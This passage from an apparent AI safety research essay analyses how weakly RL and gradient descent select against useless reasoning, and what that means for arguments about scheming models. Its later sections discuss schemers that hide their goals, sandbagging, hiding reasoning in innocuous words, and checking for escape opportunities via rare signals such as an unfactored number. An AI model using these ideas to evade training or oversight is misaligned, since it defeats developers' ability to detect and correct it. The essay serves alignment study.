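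advantage × gradient of the log probability of the answer

This makes every token in a better-than-average answer more likely, including tokens that did nothing to make the answer correct.

Suppose a model includes a useless sentence in half of its answers. Let θ be the log-odds of including it, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of including it. The gradient of the log probability with respect to θ is then +½ for an answer with the sentence and −½ for one without. Suppose also that in a group of four answers, two contain the sentence and two are correct, so the advantage is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for an incorrect one. If the sentence has no effect on correctness, the two correct answers are equally likely to be any of the six possible pairs.

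| Which answers are correct | Chance | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the sentence | 1/6 | +0.25 |
| One with and one without | 4/6 | 0 |
| Both without the sentence | 1/6 | −0.25 |

On average, reinforcement learning pushes the model neither toward nor away from useless text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows by derivation that the gradient of the log probability averages to zero over the model's own choices. Multiplying that gradient by a score that doesn't depend on the choice leaves the average at zero.

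Individual steps still push θ at random. If the model includes the sentence with probability q, the random push from one answer has a standard deviation of

standard deviation of the scores × √(q(1 − q))

Random variation in scores pushes q, the probability that the model uses a useless habit, up or down at each training step. These pushes add up over many steps, so the habit can spread or disappear by chance. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 when the model is right half the time, 0.3 when it is right 90% of the time, and 0 when it is always right, at which point the pushes stop. They also weaken as q approaches 0 or 1, because the model rarely produces the alternative, so a habit that has become nearly universal tends to stay.

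Small effects are hard to detect in this noise. If the sentence lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.1 percentage points, the average push would equal its standard error only after about a million answers, or 2,000 steps with 500 answers each. RL gives one score for a whole answer, whereas pretraining gives a separate loss for every token. This fits Carlsmith's guess that RL fine-tuning has more slack than pretraining.

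Wasted tokens lower the reward if they make the model reach its token limit. *APR* (2026) describes answers that were counted as wrong because the model was still repeating itself when it hit the limit.

### Accidental pressure on length

The details of an RL algorithm can favour longer or shorter answers even when the score ignores length. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, divides each answer's contribution by its length. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each change, it maximises the average over answers of

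(1/length) × sum over tokens of (advantage × log probability of the token)

Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues concluded that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

The two effects cancel when padding is unrelated to correctness, since the average advantage is still zero, but not once the model's reasoning has gone wrong. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so when half the answers are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If the model has made a mistake that leaves it a 10% chance of being right, its average advantage is now −0.8. Stopping at 500 tokens gives each token an average weight of −0.0016, while padding the answer to 1,000 tokens gives each one −0.0008. Training therefore discourages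 padding less than stopping, and padding becomes more likely. With a 90% chance of being right, the signs reverse and training favours stopping.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics problems. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers and reached similar accuracy. Some of the growth in length that developers had taken as a sign of better reasoning was therefore probably an artefact of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divided by length even though PPO's formula does not.

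Dividing by the standard deviation also affects waste by making the random pushes about as strong on questions that the model gets right 90% of the time as on those it gets right half the time. Only groups whose answers all get the same score give no push.

### How much reasoning models could leave out

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy by cutting reasoning short. They collected 1,880 correct answers from four models on two mathematics tests and divided the reasoning behind each answer into steps. They gave each model the first step of its own reasoning, then the first two, and so on, each time forcing it to answer at once. Once the model answered correctly, they counted all the remaining steps as redundant. They repeated the test by giving the same partial reasoning to GPT-4o mini, a model without a reasoning stage. The table gives the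 results for MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Redundant steps, model's own answers (%) | Redundant steps, outside reader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 61 | 52 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91 | 31 |

On the hardest problems, the share by the models' own answers was still between 46% and 85%. (A robustness check in the same paper gives about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 instead of 69%, without explaining the difference.)

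These figures probably overstate the waste. A lucky early guess counts as a success even if the model would have answered wrongly one step later. The test also uses the correct answer to decide where to cut, which a model can't do. When Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row mentioned the same number, it wrote 68% fewer words, but its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

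A fairer test stops the model without consulting the correct answer. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) let a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason until it gave the same answer at four consecutive paragraph breaks, typically after about 540 tokens. When allowed to continue, the model wrote another 2,388 tokens on average and got 53.2% of the questions right. Making it answer immediately lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, so some of the later reasoning was useful. Vitenko also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream at each paragraph break, which made it less likely to begin another check. The steered model wrote 588 further tokens, 75% fewer, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

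Most of the later tokens were therefore nearly useless on these questions, which were almost all school mathematics. On competition problems, the same steering lowered scores by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Checks that usually change nothing can still be worth making if the model can't predict which ones will find a mistake.

Zhai and colleagues explain the redundancy with a theorem that no model with a finite average stopping time can be optimal if the reward doesn't depend on length. They assume that a problem requires K successful steps and that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. The theorem fails if the model can detect when it has finished, because a policy that keeps making attempts until it has K successes and then stops is always correct and needs only K/p attempts on average. If the model can't detect this, another attempt always makes success slightly more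 likely, so the conclusion holds. Even then, the benefit comes from further attempts at the problem, and idle text has no effect on the reward.

### Charging for length

A length penalty pushes consistently against useless text. At 0.001 per token, a useless sentence of 20 tokens lowers the reward by 0.02. In the earlier example, the average push against the sentence would equal its standard error after about 2,500 answers, or several times as many if the rest of the answer varies a lot in length. Without the penalty, no number of answers would produce a consistent push against the sentence.

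*DLER* (2025) used the simplest length penalty, which gives no reward to answers beyond a fixed length. This shortened the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by up to 70% without loss of accuracy. Where such training did lower accuracy, merging the new weights with the original ones restored it and still cut token use by 47%. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports using 28.1% fewer tokens on average with equal or better accuracy on mathematics and programming, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) claims a 76% reduction from a method that compresses low-confidence tokens. In *ATLAS* (2026), which studied a model that reasons about images, removing the length penalty made the outputs 43.8% longer and no more accurate.

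A penalty that is too large also removes useful reasoning. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) compared a penalty of 0.01 per paragraph-like segment with one of 0.001 per token.

| Test | Accuracy, segment charge (%) | Tokens | Accuracy, token charge (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 344 | 66.6 | 92 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0 | 1,353 | 64.2 | 598 |
| GPQA | 51.5 | 3,925 | 48.0 | 3,021 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 4,502 | 40.0 | 3,165 |

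If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token is penalized 0.001, the penalty for 1,353 tokens exceeds the reward, so the model does better by guessing briefly. How a penalty treats different steps also matters. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer shortened the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by over 56%, while a fixed penalty on every step badly hurt performance on the hardest problems.

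RL without a length penalty had therefore left a lot of reasoning text that the models could do without, often a third or more. But the reduction in length isn't a pure measure of waste. The extra training can make a model better at the task, which hides some of the harm from shorter reasoning. It can also teach the model to write more densely, or to do in one forward pass what it used to write out.

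### Reasoning that has lost its use

Reasoning could also become useless during training and still persist. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes that RL reinforces whatever text tends to accompany a high reward, whether or not the text helped earn it. At first, explicit reasoning may help the model answer correctly more often. If the model later learns to find the answer in a single forward pass, the reasoning no longer affects the reward, but nothing pushes the model to stop writing it. This agrees with the calculation for the useless sentence.

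The post tests the idea on a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, an experiment in which RL taught a 7-billion-parameter model to judge loan applications by a simple hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model rarely mentioned the rule in its reasoning. It followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it reasoned first, and in 73.6% or 81.3%, depending on the prompt, when it had to answer immediately. The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, which may be right. But if guessing would give 50%, the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over guessing, so the reasoning may still have helped it apply the rule.

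Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each token and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. This dependence fell during training in 19 of the tasks, and in 18 it ended close to zero.

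They then trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning, so the format was familiar. On tasks where the written reasoning had ended up unimportant to the answer and too vague for an outside model to use, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on average when the model was trained without reasoning. On the other tasks, it was 18 points higher with reasoning. RL had therefore left in place reasoning that the model didn't need. Only some of that reasoning was vestigial, because in many tasks the answer had hardly depended on it to begin with.

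The unused reasoning also displaced reasoning that would have improved accuracy. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the model barely used its reasoning, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions from a stronger model before RL. With 64 or more solutions, the answers came to depend on the reasoning, and final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. RL alone had not produced this improvement, presumably because the model seldom wrote such reasoning before training.

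Useless reasoning sometimes shrinks during training. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to choose between several candidate answers, and the models' reasoning quickly shrank, often to a repeated phrase from the instructions. Models trained without any reasoning did only slightly worse. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), reasoning grew, peaked and then became shorter while accuracy kept rising. Neither result shows why the reasoning shrank. The cause could have been an accidental length bias or a small risk of error in each extra step.

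Strange-looking text can also be useful. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models, several of which mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models received only the legible parts of it. But across repeated answers to the same question, illegible reasoning was not linked to better or worse results, so it may have been another way of writing the same useful steps.

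Reasoning can become vestigial only if the model can do the same computation in a single forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on the most serial tasks, a transformer's accuracy depends entirely on what it has written, regardless of how it was trained. For simpler tasks, a commenter on the vestigial reasoning post argues that a length penalty would remove most useless text. The post's author agrees but warns that the penalty might also train models to hide reasoning in fewer, innocent-looking words.

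### Computation without a token cost

Computation inside the forward pass that has no effect on the reward gets no average push, just like a useless token, but it gets random pushes only in some cases. The model samples a useless token, so random variation in the scores moves that token's probability. An internal computation that changes no token's probability has no gradient, just as in pretraining. One that changes the probabilities slightly gets random pushes, plus an average push that depends on its effect on the reward.

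*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a possible example in a chess model that reasons in internal states instead of words. Replacing the content of those states with random noise hardly changed how often the model chose a legal move, either before or after RL. RL apparently neither removed this content nor made it useful for choosing legal moves.

Even if a third of a model's written reasoning is unnecessary, that doesn't suggest that a third of its network is, because written reasoning can grow by thousands of tokens without taking neurons or layers from anything else, whereas a circuit occupies capacity that the network might use. A penalty on the length of the reasoning doesn't act on internal waste either. It may even increase internal computation, because a model avoids the penalty when it reasons within the forward pass instead of in writing.

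## What the arguments about scheming need from selection

Arguments for and against expecting schemers often depend on how strongly training selects between networks that perform almost equally well. Strong selection could make schemers unlikely even if most possible goals lead to scheming. But weak selection doesn't by itself make them likely, since it also weakens some of the arguments for expecting them.

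### A hundred halvings

Carlsmith compares the counting argument to a claim that nobody could build a car because most arrangements of car parts don't work. That claim leaves out how carefully engineers choose the arrangement. He also gives an example in which a hundred halvings cancel odds of 2^100 to one, a ratio he says he made up. The example assumes that each gradient step supplies at least one halving, or one "bit" of selection. The halvings would then take at most a hundred steps, a tiny part of a run with millions.

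A halving helps only if it removes schemers and leaves the alternatives. Training on mathematics problems rules out many networks, but a schemer and an honest model may solve the problems equally well. If so, ruling out networks that can't solve them leaves the ratio at 2^100. To change the ratio, training has to act on a difference between the two, which in the speed argument is the loss caused by the schemer's extra reasoning.

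Suppose this reasoning adds 30 millionths of a nat per token, roughly the estimated effect of losing 0.1% of Chinchilla's parameters. After n tokens, the honest model has given the text a higher probability than the schemer by a factor of about

e^(0.00003n)

This reaches 2^100 after about 2.3 million tokens, or roughly half of a large batch. A statistician who could compare the two networks directly would have far more than 100 bits of evidence over a whole run.

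Gradient descent can't make that comparison, because it changes a single network in small steps. By the earlier estimate, AdamW would take about 56,000 steps to halve the strength of a component that does this much harm, and plain gradient descent would take over 100 million. A hundred halvings under AdamW would take about 5.6 million steps, or over half a million with a tenth of the gradient noise. The OLMo run used as an example lasted about 145,000 steps. These figures are only a rough guide, because halving a component's strength is not the same as halving a set of possible goals. But they suggest that a disadvantage of this size supplies far less than one bit of selection per step.

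Training could select much more strongly against other parts of scheming. Carlsmith thinks a model can easily work out that scheming serves its goals, but would find it harder to tell whether a chance to escape is real or a trap, and harder still to get away with sabotage. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, directly lowers the reward whenever developers can check the work. If it lowered the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the average push against it in RL would equal its standard error after about 400 answers, compared with a million for the effect of 0.1 points in the earlier example.

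Such strong pressure would select against sandbagging, but not necessarily against schemers. Carlsmith points out that a schemer doesn't have to sabotage its work, so it can behave exactly like a model that wants reward until it sees a good opportunity. He suggests that developers could select against that kind of schemer by putting models under time pressure, making them plan in readable text and setting traps that take more thought to detect. These measures might also make the models less useful.

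### When both differences are in the noise

If the size of the scratchpad or the time when training stops can outweigh a 0.1% loss of compute, it can also outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. Carlsmith's upper estimate of that benefit was 0.0001% of the parameters. Under the corrected formula, this is worth about 28 billionths of a nat for a model of Chinchilla's size, a thousandth of what 0.1% of the parameters is worth.

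If the schemer's extra reasoning and simpler goal matter only through their effects on the loss, selection too weak to penalise the extra reasoning is also too weak to favour the simpler goal. Somewhat stronger selection could penalise the extra reasoning without favouring the simpler goal. Training could do the reverse only if Carlsmith's estimates are badly wrong, or if it favours simplicity for some reason other than the loss.

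Weak selection also undermines another argument for expecting schemers, which Carlsmith calls the "nearest max-reward goal" story. By the time a model understands that it is in training, its goal probably still earns less than the maximum reward. Turning the model into a schemer might be the easiest way for training to raise the reward, since so many goals would lead it to scheme. But this requires training to keep pushing for the remaining reward, and weak selection might leave the model with its imperfect goal.

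If the differences are too small to matter, Carlsmith says the probability of scheming depends on "the prior you came in with". His own prior relies only partly on counting goals. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob will eat when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob might prefer Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a weak guide. Similarly, Carlsmith takes scheming seriously partly because there are so many schemer-like goals, but he doesn't treat every goal as equally likely.

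*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects counting arguments altogether. It argues that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks should always memorise their training data and fail on new examples, which is false. This is a good objection to treating every possible network as equally likely. But it doesn't show that whatever leads networks to generalise also leads them away from scheming.

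Someone who thinks selection for speed is weak can still have a low prior for scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 forum post, guesses that speed costs don't matter for models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It proposes starting with such a model that begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then giving it a similar amount of RL with a mild length penalty. The post gives a 75% probability that the scheming would survive.

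Yet the same author lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold. The main reason is that reasoning models learn mostly from human text, in which people rarely work hard on mathematics or programming as part of a secret plan for power. RL adds relatively little information, so it may leave this pattern in place. The author acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on how developers train future models. If it is right, weak selection preserves the mostly harmless behavior that models learn from human text.

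### Compact weights and fast computation

Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that ordinary training doesn't select for speed at all. A network can't learn a computation that is too long for it, but among those that fit, they expect regularisation such as weight decay to penalise complexity. A faster circuit would then have an advantage only if it also used fewer parameters.

This agrees with most of the theory above, except that a long computation can still raise the loss by taking up layers that the task needs.

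Selection for compact weights favours schemers only if their simpler goals save more parameters than their extra reasoning needs. Weight decay could favour a simpler goal even when the goal has no effect on the loss, but Carlsmith observes that the network may also have to store the schemer's extra reasoning in its weights. Some of his rough calculations put the saving from a simpler goal at only around 100 parameters. The schemer could still be the more compact model if its extra reasoning used planning circuits that the network needs anyway.

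Even a somewhat larger saving would have almost no effect through weight decay. In the earlier example of two circuits that do the same work, if one saved 0.0001% of the squared weight, weight decay would take over 11 billion steps to halve the ratio between them. A goal stored in fewer but larger weights could have a higher penalty.

### A goal that forms early

In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020), Mark Xu argues that a model may start to scheme before training has given it the intended goal. As the model's goal gets closer to the intended one, fewer examples reveal the difference. He estimates that if the two goals agree in 99% of cases, each further small correction brings 99% less benefit. Meanwhile the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works. In Xu's toy example, it becomes able to deceive its developers at step 125, long before its goal is correct.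 From then on it performs well for instrumental reasons, so training no longer pushes its goal toward the intended one. Xu says the example leaves out many of the dynamics of real training.

The last part of the argument is consistent with the theory of the gradient. If two goals and the small changes between them all lead to exactly the same outputs, the gradient doesn't push the model toward either goal. But a zero gradient doesn't keep the goal from changing. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that a schemer's goal might "float around", since its content no longer affects how the model behaves. Weight decay could also change it.

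Training could still act on the extra computation that a schemer's reasoning takes. Carlsmith describes a process that favours speed strongly enough to turn an early schemer into a model that only seeks reward. If the process put more weight on simple goals, it could turn a reward-seeker into a schemer. In both cases, enough training would produce the favoured kind of model, whichever came first. Carlsmith worries more about path dependence, where a schemer that forms early could survive even though the same process would favour a non-schemer in a direct comparison.

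To remove an early schemer, training has to build a direct motive for good performance while the model still relies on its instrumental reasoning. That motive may bring little or no benefit until it is strong enough to make the instrumental reasoning unnecessary. Even a large advantage in the final network would not help if the first small steps toward it didn't raise the reward.

Experiments on small networks show that training can sometimes replace a working strategy. Some networks switched from copying labels in their input to using stored labels, and strong weight decay made others replace memorised sums with a general rule. But replacement became slow and unreliable when the circuits for the old and new strategies needed similar weights. Later training could therefore remove an early schemer, but a disadvantage of 0.1% seems unlikely to be enough to remove it within one run.

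The need for small steps can also stop training from creating a schemer. Carlsmith discusses an example from Hubinger in which a model at first wants gold coins only in the current episode (the period over which training rewards it), and training changes it to want gold coins over all time. Gradient descent can make this change only if giving the model a slightly longer time horizon already raises its reward. Carlsmith considers this requirement a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would create a long-term goal because that goal leads to scheming.

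The objection doesn't apply if the model acquires a long-term goal for some other reason, as Xu's argument allows. But before the model understands its situation, training penalises such a goal whenever pursuing it lowers the current reward. A commenter on Xu's post adds that a model doesn't start with long-term goals and has no incentive to develop the sophisticated reasoning they require. If a non-schemer forms first for these reasons, path dependence would protect it the same way it protects an early schemer.

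### Objections to the 0.1% figure

Carlsmith credits Ryan Greenblatt with the objection that much of the schemer's reasoning could run in parallel with useful work instead of delaying it. The reasoning would then take a smaller share of the compute. For example, if it used only 1% of the network's width during ten of its 10,000 steps, it would take 0.001% of the compute instead of 0.1%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, losing the same share of the parameters would raise the loss by about 0.3 millionths of a nat.

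A model could also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out every time. This takes fewer serial steps but more storage. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion may take up the same sort of space as a goal, so it could offset some of the space saved by having a simpler goal. He makes a similar point about models that keep the conclusion in an external memory.

Storing the conclusion could also cause the schemer to lose its original goal. Carlsmith suggests that once the stored conclusion produces the good behaviour, SGD might keep it and remove the goal that led to it. Weight decay would then gradually erase any weights that served only that goal, leaving a model that performs well without a further aim. This wouldn't happen if the network also used those weights for other computations, or if the model still had to consult its goal during training.

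Checking for an opportunity to escape is harder to replace with a stored conclusion, because the answer can change. Mark Xu suggests that a model could look for something very unlikely to appear in training, such as the factors of a large number that nobody has factored. It could also check only once every 100 episodes. If the model checks through written reasoning, this would cut the average computation spent on checking to a hundredth. If it checks inside the network, this would free capacity only if the same neurons could do something useful in the other 99 episodes. Waiting for such a clear signal also has a drawback for the schemer because, as Carlsmith points out, the model may meanwhile help humans make escape harder.

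Spare layers reduce only the pressure to remove the reasoning. If the network has layers it doesn't need, the schemer can still perform the ten extra steps there without displacing useful computation or increasing the loss. The pruning studies suggest that most layers contribute at least a little, so the pressure is probably small but not zero.
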